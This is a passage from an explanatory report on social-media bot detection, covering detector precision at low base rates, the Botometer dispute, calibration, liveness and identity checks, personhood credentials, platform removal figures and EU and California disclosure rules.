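The top of the fraction is the share of all accounts that are fake and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged, fake or not. Katyal's history model had a recall of 0.882 and a false positive rate of 0.034. The table applies those rates to 100,000 accounts.

| Base rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
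| 43%, as in Katyal's test | 37,926 | 1,938 | 95% |
| 15% | 13,230 | 2,890 | 82% |
| 5% | 4,410 | 3,230 | 58% |
| 1% | 882 | 3,366 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 3,397 | 2.5% |

The detector has the same recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ in every row. Its precision falls below 50% when the base rate is under $f/(r+f)$, which is 3.7% here. Most of the profile photos that the eye-position check flagged were real, also because fake ones are rare.

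The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 14 mistakes on 416 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0% to 5.6%, so at a 5% base rate, precision could be between about 45% and 70%.

### A stricter threshold or a second check

A moderator can raise precision by flagging only the highest scores. Katyal gives error rates for only one threshold, but if the scores of bots and people follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 0.1% of people would still catch about 47% of bots.

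The other option is to act only on accounts that also fail a second check. Suppose this check catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine users. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only 0.17% of genuine users fail both. But if it flags 30% of the genuine users whom the first detector wrongly flagged, 1.02% of all genuine users fail both.

| Rule | Flagged at a 5% base rate | Precision | Flagged at 0.1% | Precision |
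|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4,410 bots, 3,230 people | 58% | 88 bots, 3,397 people | 2.5% |
| Stricter threshold | 2,340 bots, 95 people | 96% | 47 bots, 100 people | 32% |
| Two checks, unrelated mistakes | 3,528 bots, 162 people | 96% | 71 bots, 170 people | 29% |
| Two checks, overlapping mistakes | 3,528 bots, 969 people | 78% | 71 bots, 1,019 people | 6.5% |

In practice, checks usually overlap. When Katyal added content features to the history model, the improvement was only enough to raise precision from 58% to 68% at a 5% base rate.

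The stricter threshold is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of genuine users, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 genuine accounts with no false alarms. Few of the tests described so far included that many genuine accounts.

### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) made the base-rate argument with real accounts in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to US and German politicians, openly declared bots, and users whom Botometer's own developers had labelled. Botometer's AUC was a respectable 0.85. The researchers then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study of a German election. Botometer flagged only about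 20% of the bots (recall), and 59% of the accounts it flagged were bots (precision). With only German politicians as the human accounts, precision was 24%.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a researcher's list of bots depended on the date.

Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked those results by hand. If bots made up 5% of Twitter instead, the error rates Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found would mean that about 30% of the accounts flagged as bots were actually bots.

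A published study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 51.8%. They examined every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and judged none to be a bot. They also examined 121 flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. They found no automation in 116, many of which belonged to doctors and scientists posting under their own names, and the other five were harmless.

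They also argue that the threshold researchers choose determines their result. An example in *Botometer 101*, by Botometer's makers, supports this. Yang and colleagues compared tweets about Apple shares with tweets about two cryptocurrencies. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7.

Gallwitz and Kreil go too far, however, when they say the best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero. Even with no bots in a sample of 109, up to 2.7% of the 270,572 flagged accounts, or about 7,000, could still be bots. They also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had rated human.

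### The replies

Botometer's makers first responded by improving the detector. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues tested version 4 on Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts and reported an F1 of 0.84 with the US politicians and 0.80 with the German ones. But about two-thirds of the accounts in both tests were bots, so a detector that flagged every account would have scored 0.78 in the US test and 0.80 in the German one.

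They also noted that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had assumed that all politicians' accounts were human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by examining the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. Only one showed any automation, because she had linked her Facebook account to post to Twitter as well. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues give the fullest reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They object that many public figures have social media teams run their accounts, so those accounts don't represent ordinary users. They also say that critics should judge a detector by its own definition of a bot. Botometer's definition includes partly automated accounts, but Gallwitz and Kreil counted people who post through apps as human. They also argue that the failure of one supervised detector doesn't discredit the whole field, which includes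 methods for finding groups of accounts.

The last point is right, since coordination detection doesn't share most of Botometer's weaknesses. The first is a fair objection to tests on members of Congress, but not to those on the 109 followers and the 121 vaccine accounts, who were mostly ordinary users that Botometer had flagged. The definition of a bot doesn't explain much of the error either. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight of the 109 as having posted through a game or from another site, and even if all eight count as bots, precision is only 7%.

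Cresci and colleagues also point to cases where platforms removed malicious accounts that researchers had found. These cases show that a detector can supply good leads, but most of its leads could still be wrong. Cresci and colleagues concede that bot detection is nowhere near solved and, like the critics, recommend checking some of the results by hand.

Some researchers have instead checked one detector against another. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that Botometer classed 25.3% of accounts as bots and that Bot Sentinel, which looks for inappropriate accounts more broadly, flagged 26.5%. The paper treats the similar totals as evidence that Botometer measured the share of bots accurately. But the tools agreed on only 61.9% of the accounts, and they would have agreed on 61.6% if each had flagged its share at random, assuming both percentages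 refer to the same accounts. The similar totals are therefore no reason to trust either tool's classification of an individual account.

### What language models add to the dispute

In 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". The Rome accounts were arguably already an example. The fox8 botnet, discovered a year later, is a clearer case of software posing as people, although it mostly promoted cryptocurrency rather than a political cause. Botometer missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts, so the discovery doesn't vindicate that tool.

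Language models also undermine the method both sides used to settle their argument, which was to read the flagged accounts. In 2022, an account that answered questions sensibly and wrote about its work was almost certainly human. Now a language model can write all of that, so a flagged account that convinces a reviewer may be a false alarm or a good fake. Yang and Menczer already faced this problem in their fox8 field trial.

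Reviewers need evidence that does not depend on how human the writing seems, such as login records, a stolen photo, or accounts that act together. Outsiders can find stolen photos and coordinated accounts but cannot get login records, so their estimates of precision will probably become less reliable.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the accounts it scores at 0.8 are fake. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, then average the gaps between each band's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each band by its number of accounts.

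When Feng and colleagues edited known bots, this error rose by an average of 28.4%, to about 0.26, for their ChatGPT-based detectors. If such a detector is overconfident by that amount at every confidence level, its verdicts at 80% confidence are right only about 54% of the time. A moderator who suspends every account above a fixed confidence threshold would then suspend more genuine users without seeing any change in the scores.

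Even a well-calibrated detector needs adjusting when the base rate changes. If a score $p$ was accurate in a test with base rate $\pi$, the probability $p'$ in a population with base rate $\pi'$ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Katyal's model was well calibrated in a test where 43% of the accounts were bots. An account that the model scores at 0.8 has a 22% chance of being a bot where 5% of accounts are bots, and about a 0.5% chance where 0.1% are.

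This correction assumes that bots and people still score as they did in the test, so it doesn't help if bots now score lower. A moderator can detect that change only by testing the detector again on recent accounts.

### Which genuine users detectors flag

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3.4% of genuine users overall, but the rate is 12% in a group that makes up a tenth of genuine users and 2.4% among everyone else. That group then accounts for 35% of the false alarms. If 5% of accounts are fake both inside and outside the group, precision is 28% inside it and 65% outside.

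Language is the best-documented difference. Botometer separated US politicians from bots with an AUC of 0.93. For German politicians and German bots, its language-independent score had an AUC of only 0.76, and the version that also used English wording had 0.69. The training data help to explain this. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 papers on detection algorithms and found that many of the datasets came from X, concerned political events and were mostly in English.

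The evidence is thinner for people who write English as a second language. The German results are about people writing in German, and the higher AI scores of LinkedIn posts from Brazil may only reflect more use of AI. Caution is still justified, because anyone who has a chatbot correct their English is in the same position as the shop owner who uses ChatGPT to word posts.

Very active people also risk being flagged as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of tweets about masks in which researchers checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts, many of which simply tweeted a lot. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), Botometer also tended to misclassify people who posted often through connected apps or in several languages.

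But detectors may be less accurate for the least active users. More than 20% of the 109 party followers had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got close to the maximum score. Katyal's history model was also weakest on the quarter of accounts with the fewest posts, where its AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.996 for the third quarter and 0.979 for the most active.

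### Making the decision

Begin with the cost of each mistake, because it determines how certain a moderator needs to be. If acting against a fake brings a benefit $B$ and acting against a genuine user does harm $H$, then acting is worthwhile when the probability that the account is fake exceeds

$$\frac{H}{B+H}$$

The ratios in this table are only examples. Each platform has to choose its own, and a dating site's will differ from a gardening forum's.

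| Response | Harm to a genuine user, relative to the benefit of acting on a fake | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person review the account | 1/19 | 5% |
| Ask the owner for more evidence | 1/4 | 20% |
| Limit the account's reach for a few days | Equal | 50% |
| Suspend it, with a right of appeal | 9 times | 90% |
| Ban it permanently or name it publicly as a fake | 99 times | 99% |

The probability has to be for the individual account, because a batch of flagged accounts may have a precision of 90% while the accounts just above the threshold are much less likely to be fake.

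Next, estimate the base rate for the accounts under examination, since new accounts replying to a celebrity will include more fakes than a platform as a whole. If a detector flags a share $q$ of them, and a recent test has established its recall and false positive rate for similar accounts, the base rate is about

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With Katyal's error rates, if a detector flags 7.64% of accounts, the estimated base rate of fakes is 5%. This method is unreliable when fakes are rare. If the detector flags 3.48%, the estimate is 0.1%, but it rises to nearly 0.6% if the true false positive rate is 3.0% instead of 3.4%, and becomes negative if the true rate is 3.6%. When fakes are this rare, it is better to check a random sample by hand. If 300 randomly chosen accounts include no fakes, the base rate is probably below 1%.

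The next step is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. Two AI-text detectors will often make the same mistake about someone who writes with a chatbot, so the second adds little. A reverse image search or a check for coordinated retweets is more useful because it doesn't depend on the person's prose style. Inactive users need extra care because an account with one post and no followers looks suspicious on several history features at once, though they all reflect the same lack of activity. Scores also fluctuate, so it is worth repeating a borderline check on another day and saving the evidence.

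Clusters are worth reviewing before single accounts. At a base rate of 0.1%, Katyal's model would flag almost 3,500 of 100,000 accounts. Reading them at three minutes each would take 174 hours and turn up about one bot every two hours. Forty accounts that share a face, or that keep retweeting the same obscure posts, take two hours to read and may all have the same operator. The reviewer still has to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a campaign app that posts for its users. The reviewer should also check each account before suspending it, because a real supporter may have been retweeting the same posts.

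Reviewers should see flagged accounts mixed with unflagged ones, without the detector's scores. Otherwise they will expect bots and be biased toward seeing them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend sampling each language separately and measuring the agreement between the reviewers and the detector with a statistic that corrects for chance.

Yang and colleagues warn that an automated account isn't necessarily deceptive, and that some people have used Botometer scores to dismiss opponents as bots. A high score may justify a closer look, but suspending an account as fake requires evidence that it misrepresents who runs it.

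Finally, the platform should tell the owner what the account did to cause the suspension, and let them appeal to a person. Ng and colleagues recommend both an accessible appeal process and an explanation of the verdict. A well-written letter should not be enough to win an appeal, because a language model can write one for every account in a botnet. Successful appeals also reveal false positives, but not all of them, because people who rarely log in may never notice the suspension. Moderators should therefore re-examine a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

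## Asking accounts to prove there is a person behind them

A moderator who can't settle a case from an account's photo, posts or history can ask its owner for something a generator can't easily supply. X began doing this in October 2026. When its systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X asks the owner for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead. Flagged accounts have to complete the test, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026).

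Passing X's check shows that a person was present at that moment, but the same person may have answered for 50 other accounts, and a program may take over a minute later. A hired employee who types every post for an invented woman's account can also pass without trickery, so the check tests only for automation.

### What each request can establish

| Request | Did a person take part? | Does it limit people to one account? | Does it confirm the owner's name? |
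|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Not necessarily | Weakly, because numbers are cheap | No |
| Monthly payment | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | Probably | No | No |
| Selfie video or hand wave | Yes, unless a forgery gets through | Only if the platform compares faces | No |
| Identity document and selfie | Yes, unless a forgery gets through | Yes, if somebody compares the documents | Yes |
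| Personhood credential | Yes, on the day of enrolment | Yes, for each issuer | No |

Entering a phone code shows that a person or program could read a text message sent to the number provided. Operators can buy this verification for an X or Instagram account for about ten cents.

A subscription fee deters fake accounts only by making them more expensive. According to Social Media Today, X reasoned that anyone with a bank account who pays $8 a month is probably human, since bot farms couldn't afford thousands of subscriptions. Subscriptions would add $8,000 a month to the $2,845 cost of the automated operation with 1,000 accounts. That would nearly quadruple its costs, but the new total of about $11 per account is still less than a tenth of what a troll farm with human writers pays. A spammer who earns only a few dollars per account would probably give up.

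A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone or computer, which the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The website checks that the device holds the right key but receives no fingerprint or picture. This protects privacy, but it also means the website can't detect whether one person has unlocked keys for many accounts. Face ID and Touch ID have the same limitation.

Identity-document checks usually compare a selfie with the photo on the document. Mobile ID World's *X Prepares Selfie-Based IDV Feature* describes how Au10tix, which X uses for some checks, does this to link a face to the name and address on the ID. A document check is the only request in the table that would expose the hired employee, and only if the platform compares the name on the document with the name on the profile. LinkedIn has offered members free identity checks since 2023, and separately lets them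 confirm a job through a work email address. The email address is evidence about the employer, but an impostor who controls a company's mail system could confirm jobs for any number of invented colleagues.

### Camera checks

Liveness detection checks whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). Active checks require the user to blink, smile or turn their head, while passive ones analyse the image without requiring any action (Che, 2026, *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*). The British company iProov sells a method in which the screen shines changing colours onto the user's face and software examines the reflections.

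Laboratories report two error rates for such a system, the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects. As with any detector, a vendor can adjust the threshold to lower one rate, but this raises the other.

Ping Identity, which sells identity software, distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a false face, such as a photo, a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the software. Attackers can use synthetic video in either. A good laboratory score against masks and screens is therefore a poor guide to how well a system handles injected video. Stopping injection requires evidence that the pictures came from a real camera on a device that nobody has tampered with. Asking for a blink or a wave also gives less protection than it used to,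 because video generators can produce both.

Genuine people sometimes fail liveness checks too. iProov's system had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory tests for an industry certificate it earned in 2024, but Che notes that the certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. In a survey by Face Equality International, a campaign group, 58% of respondents with facial differences who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. E-gates also compare faces with passports, so the figure doesn't measure liveness detection alone. Some survivors of acid attacks cannot blink, and India's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that there must be alternatives to checks that require it.

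People who never respond to the challenge will probably outnumber those who try it and fail. With bots making up 5% of 100,000 accounts, Katyal's history model flagged 4,410 bots and 3,230 people. Suppose the platform challenges every flagged account and suspends those that don't pass. If 90% of the bots fail and 10% of the people refuse or never see the request, the platform would suspend 3,969 bots and 327 people. At the laboratory error rate, only four of those people would have tried the camera check and been rejected. Precision would rise from 58% to 92%. If only 0.1% of accounts were bots, however, the platform would suspend 79 bots and 344 people, so most suspensions would still be mistakes.

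The 90% figure is a guess, and the true figure depends on who runs the bots. Truliv, a social network that requires a liveness check of every new member, concedes that anyone can hire people in low-wage countries to pass checks for fake accounts. If each check takes two minutes and labor costs $5.47 an hour, as in Musser's estimates, 1,000 checks cost about $180. An operator without staff might abandon the accounts, but the expense would be minor for one who already employs people to manage them.

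A platform could stop one worker from passing 1,000 checks by storing a template of each face and comparing every new face with the stored ones, but it would then hold a database of its users' faces. Truliv says it deletes the video and stores only the fact that the user passed. This protects members but means the company can't recognise someone who comes back.

### Personhood credentials

Cryptography offers a way to count people without identifying them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person at most one digital credential. The holder could use it on many websites, and neither the websites nor the issuer could connect those uses, even by pooling their records.

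In a typical design, the holder's phone creates a secret number $s$ and sends the issuer $c = H(s)$, where $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds $c$ to a public list. To open an account on platform $a$, the phone calculates

$$n_a = H(s, a)$$

and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone knows a secret behind one of the entries on the list, and that the same secret produced $n_a$, without revealing the secret or the entry.

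If the person tries to open a second account on platform $a$, the phone produces the same $n_a$, and the platform can refuse. On platform $b$, the phone produces $n_b$, which looks unrelated to $n_a$. If platform $a$ permanently suspends the account, it can block $n_a$ without learning the person's name.

The issuer can't tell from the cryptography whether an applicant has enrolled before. A government could check its population register. World ID, which the company Tools for Humanity develops, uses the Orb, a ball-shaped device that photographs people's irises and compares them with those already enrolled. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026, World launched proof-of-human tools for banks that combine such credentials with liveness checks. The tools also cover AI agents, so a program can act with a verified person behind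 it.

A credential therefore doesn't show that a person wrote a post. It is useful because an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from 1,000 people, or from fewer if the platform accepts several issuers and each person enrols with all of them. The operator can still rent credentials from people who don't plan to use the platform.

Renting credentials adds more to the cost of replacing suspended accounts than to the cost of writing posts. In the earlier estimate, an account cost $2 to set up and lasted 1.6 months, so 1,000 accounts cost $1,250 a month to set up and replace. If each account also needs a credential that rents for $20 and becomes useless on that platform after a suspension, the monthly cost rises to $13,750. The $20 is an invented figure, and a rich operator could pay far more. Recruiting people to rent out their credentials may be harder than paying them, because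 the operator would need about 625 new people every month, and any of them could talk to a journalist or take the account back.

Issuers can make renting harder by having credentials expire, so that the person has to appear again. That also inconveniences every honest user.

### Badges that users can buy

A badge can mislead people if they think the platform has checked more than it has. Twitter's old check mark mostly identified public figures, and X kept the same mark after it began selling it. Yang and colleagues found accounts with GAN-generated faces, some of which had bought the mark.

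On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One was the deceptive design of the blue check mark. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, so users had trouble judging whether an account was authentic. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to falsely claim that they have. The other breaches concerned X's advertising records and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers seeking public data, which they would need to detect coordinated accounts.

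The decision concerns what X told its users, so payment could still be an obstacle to bots. A badge that read "subscriber" would have been accurate. For a moderator, a paid badge is evidence only that somebody spent money on the account, unless the platform has also checked an identity document.

### Reddit's policy and the case for anonymity

Reddit has tried to check suspicious accounts while preserving anonymity. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots get an "[App]" label. Accounts that show signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting (TechSpot), may have to confirm that a person is behind them, and Reddit may restrict those that fail. Huffman promised that such requests would be rare.

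Huffman ranked the methods by how much they reveal about the user. Passkeys reveal the least, followed by services such as World ID, which can show that an account belongs to a distinct individual without giving a name. He called government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" method, and Reddit would use it only where the law requires, as in Britain and Australia. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that with any of these methods, Reddit would not learn the user's identity and the outside company would not learn the user's Reddit name.

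Reddit also decided not to police AI-written text across the site, though individual communities may. Huffman wants a human behind each account, whatever tools that person writes with. The decision fits the evidence on text detectors and spares genuine users who have a chatbot correct their English. But it also allows someone to pass the check and then paste in a chatbot's replies all day.

People who choose a synthetic face for privacy often have good reasons to hide their names from the platform too, and so do dissidents. Communities that depend on pseudonyms have long resisted mandatory ID, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*, and several Reddit users told Huffman they would leave. A platform's promise protects users only while the platform keeps it and nobody steals the data. Amnesty International (2023) objected when X gave itself permission to collect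 biometric data and employment histories. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had mostly submitted them to appeal age checks.

Adler and colleagues reply that a credential can protect anonymity better than the alternatives, because platforms that can't recognise bots will otherwise demand identity documents. The mathematics supports them on one point, since a platform that holds only $n_a$ has no name to lose, sell or hand over to the police.

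Someone whom the issuer turns away, or who lives far from the nearest Orb, may be unable to get a credential. The issuer may also know who has enrolled, even if it can't see what they do afterwards, and a government that issues credentials could refuse them to its critics. Adler and colleagues recognise these dangers and favour having several issuers. A strict limit of one account per person would also prevent someone from having separate accounts for work and for discussing depression, so a platform that values anonymity should allow several accounts per credential.

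Credentials also make wrongful suspensions more harmful. Today, a person who is wrongly suspended can open another account, but a blocked credential could keep them out permanently, so the platform needs to be more certain before it blocks one.

X's purges have increasingly caught genuine users, according to *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026). A liveness check could help those users if it comes before a suspension and lets them quickly show they are human. It helps less if they have no person to appeal to. PPC Land reports that one Reddit user told Huffman that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as automated, and that sending videos of herself hadn't restored her account. Users also feared that opponents would report them as bots to force them through a check, because Reddit plans to count comments calling an account a bot as one of its signals.

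The platform should therefore ask for proof only when it has other evidence that an account is fake, and offer at least one method that needs no camera. The earlier table of responses puts the threshold for requesting more evidence at a 20% probability that the account is fake. That threshold is reasonable for requesting a passkey but too low for requesting a passport.

### What removal figures show

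Platforms often cite the number of accounts they have removed as evidence that their enforcement works.

| Platform | Period | Accounts removed or acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | April to June 2025 | 687 million |
| Facebook | July to September 2025 | 692 million |
| Facebook | October to December 2025 | 1.1 billion |
| Reddit | An average day, as of March 2026 | 100,000 |
| X | July 2026 announcement, AI chatbot accounts only | 42,000 |

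The Facebook figures come from Meta (2026) and from Meta's evidence to the UK Parliament, and the X figure comes from The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In an analysis reported by PPC Land, the advertising group VAB put Facebook's total for all of 2025 at 3.5 billion, which is more than the number of people who use Facebook in a month.

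Facebook's total rose by 60% between the middle and the end of 2025, but this doesn't show that enforcement improved, because operators may have created more accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day. If Meta began to catch the same bots during registration, the published total would fall even though protection had improved slightly. The total also includes personal profiles that people have made for their pets or businesses, which break Facebook's rules without deceiving anyone.

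Meta says that, of the fake accounts it acted on last quarter, it found 99.9% before any user reported them. Fake accounts that nobody has noticed don't lower this percentage, so it doesn't measure recall.

An estimate of how many fakes remain is more useful than a count of removals. Meta estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, so their share rose along with the removals. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt the 4% figure because of the fake profiles they see, and outsiders have no way to check it.

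Together, the two kinds of figure give a rough idea of how long fakes survive. Meta removes 1.1 billion a quarter, or about 12 million a day. If Facebook has 2 billion daily users and 5% of them are fake, that makes 100 million fakes. If their number is stable, a fake lasts about eight days on average. But Meta catches many within minutes. If 90% disappear that quickly, the rest, which are the ones users meet, must last about 12 weeks on average.

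Meta also publishes two measures of its mistakes, one as a share of all content and the other based on the share of its actions that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so around one action in 11 or 12 was wrong. The two measures are compatible. For example, if users post 100 billion items and Meta removes 1 billion of them, 90 million by mistake, precision is 91% and the wrongly removed items are 0.09% of everything posted. Neither figure is specific to fake accounts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

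Large totals are also a poor measure of organised deception. In the first half of 2026, Meta reported disrupting six influence networks, from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan. Their accounts would be too few to notice in a total of a billion, most of which are presumably crude spam.

A count of the accounts that failed a liveness check would have the same weakness if published alone. To judge X's check, an outsider would need to know how many account owners passed, failed or never answered, how many who failed later won an appeal, and how many accounts that passed turned out to be bots.

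### When the law requires disclosure

Legislators have mostly let platforms decide whether to verify their users, and have put duties on the people who make or run bots. The EU's AI Act has four relevant rules in Article 50, and set them to apply from 2 August 2026.

A company that supplies an AI system meant to talk to people must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that supplies a generator must mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally must disclose when they have used it to make a deepfake or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market longer to comply with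 the marking rule, so anyone relying on that rule for an older generator should check the amended Act.

These rules apply very differently to different kinds of accounts. A shop owner who has ChatGPT word her posts doesn't have to label them, because shoe advertisements are not normally a matter of public interest. A chatbot that poses as a flirtatious receptionist should disclose that it is AI. An employee hired to post under an invented name and a synthetic face has no duty under the first rule, because the people he writes to are dealing with a human, and it is debatable whether a portrait that doesn't show a real person counts as a deepfake.

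California's law is narrower and older. Since July 2019, the state has banned using an undeclared bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are done entirely or almost entirely by software. An operator who has somebody approve each post could argue that the account isn't a bot.

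Fraudsters in other countries will not add a label because of either law. The laws are more useful to platforms, which can require labels on permitted bots, as Reddit does. A platform can then remove an unlabelled bot without proving that it spread false claims or cheated anyone, though the moderator still has to show that software runs the account.
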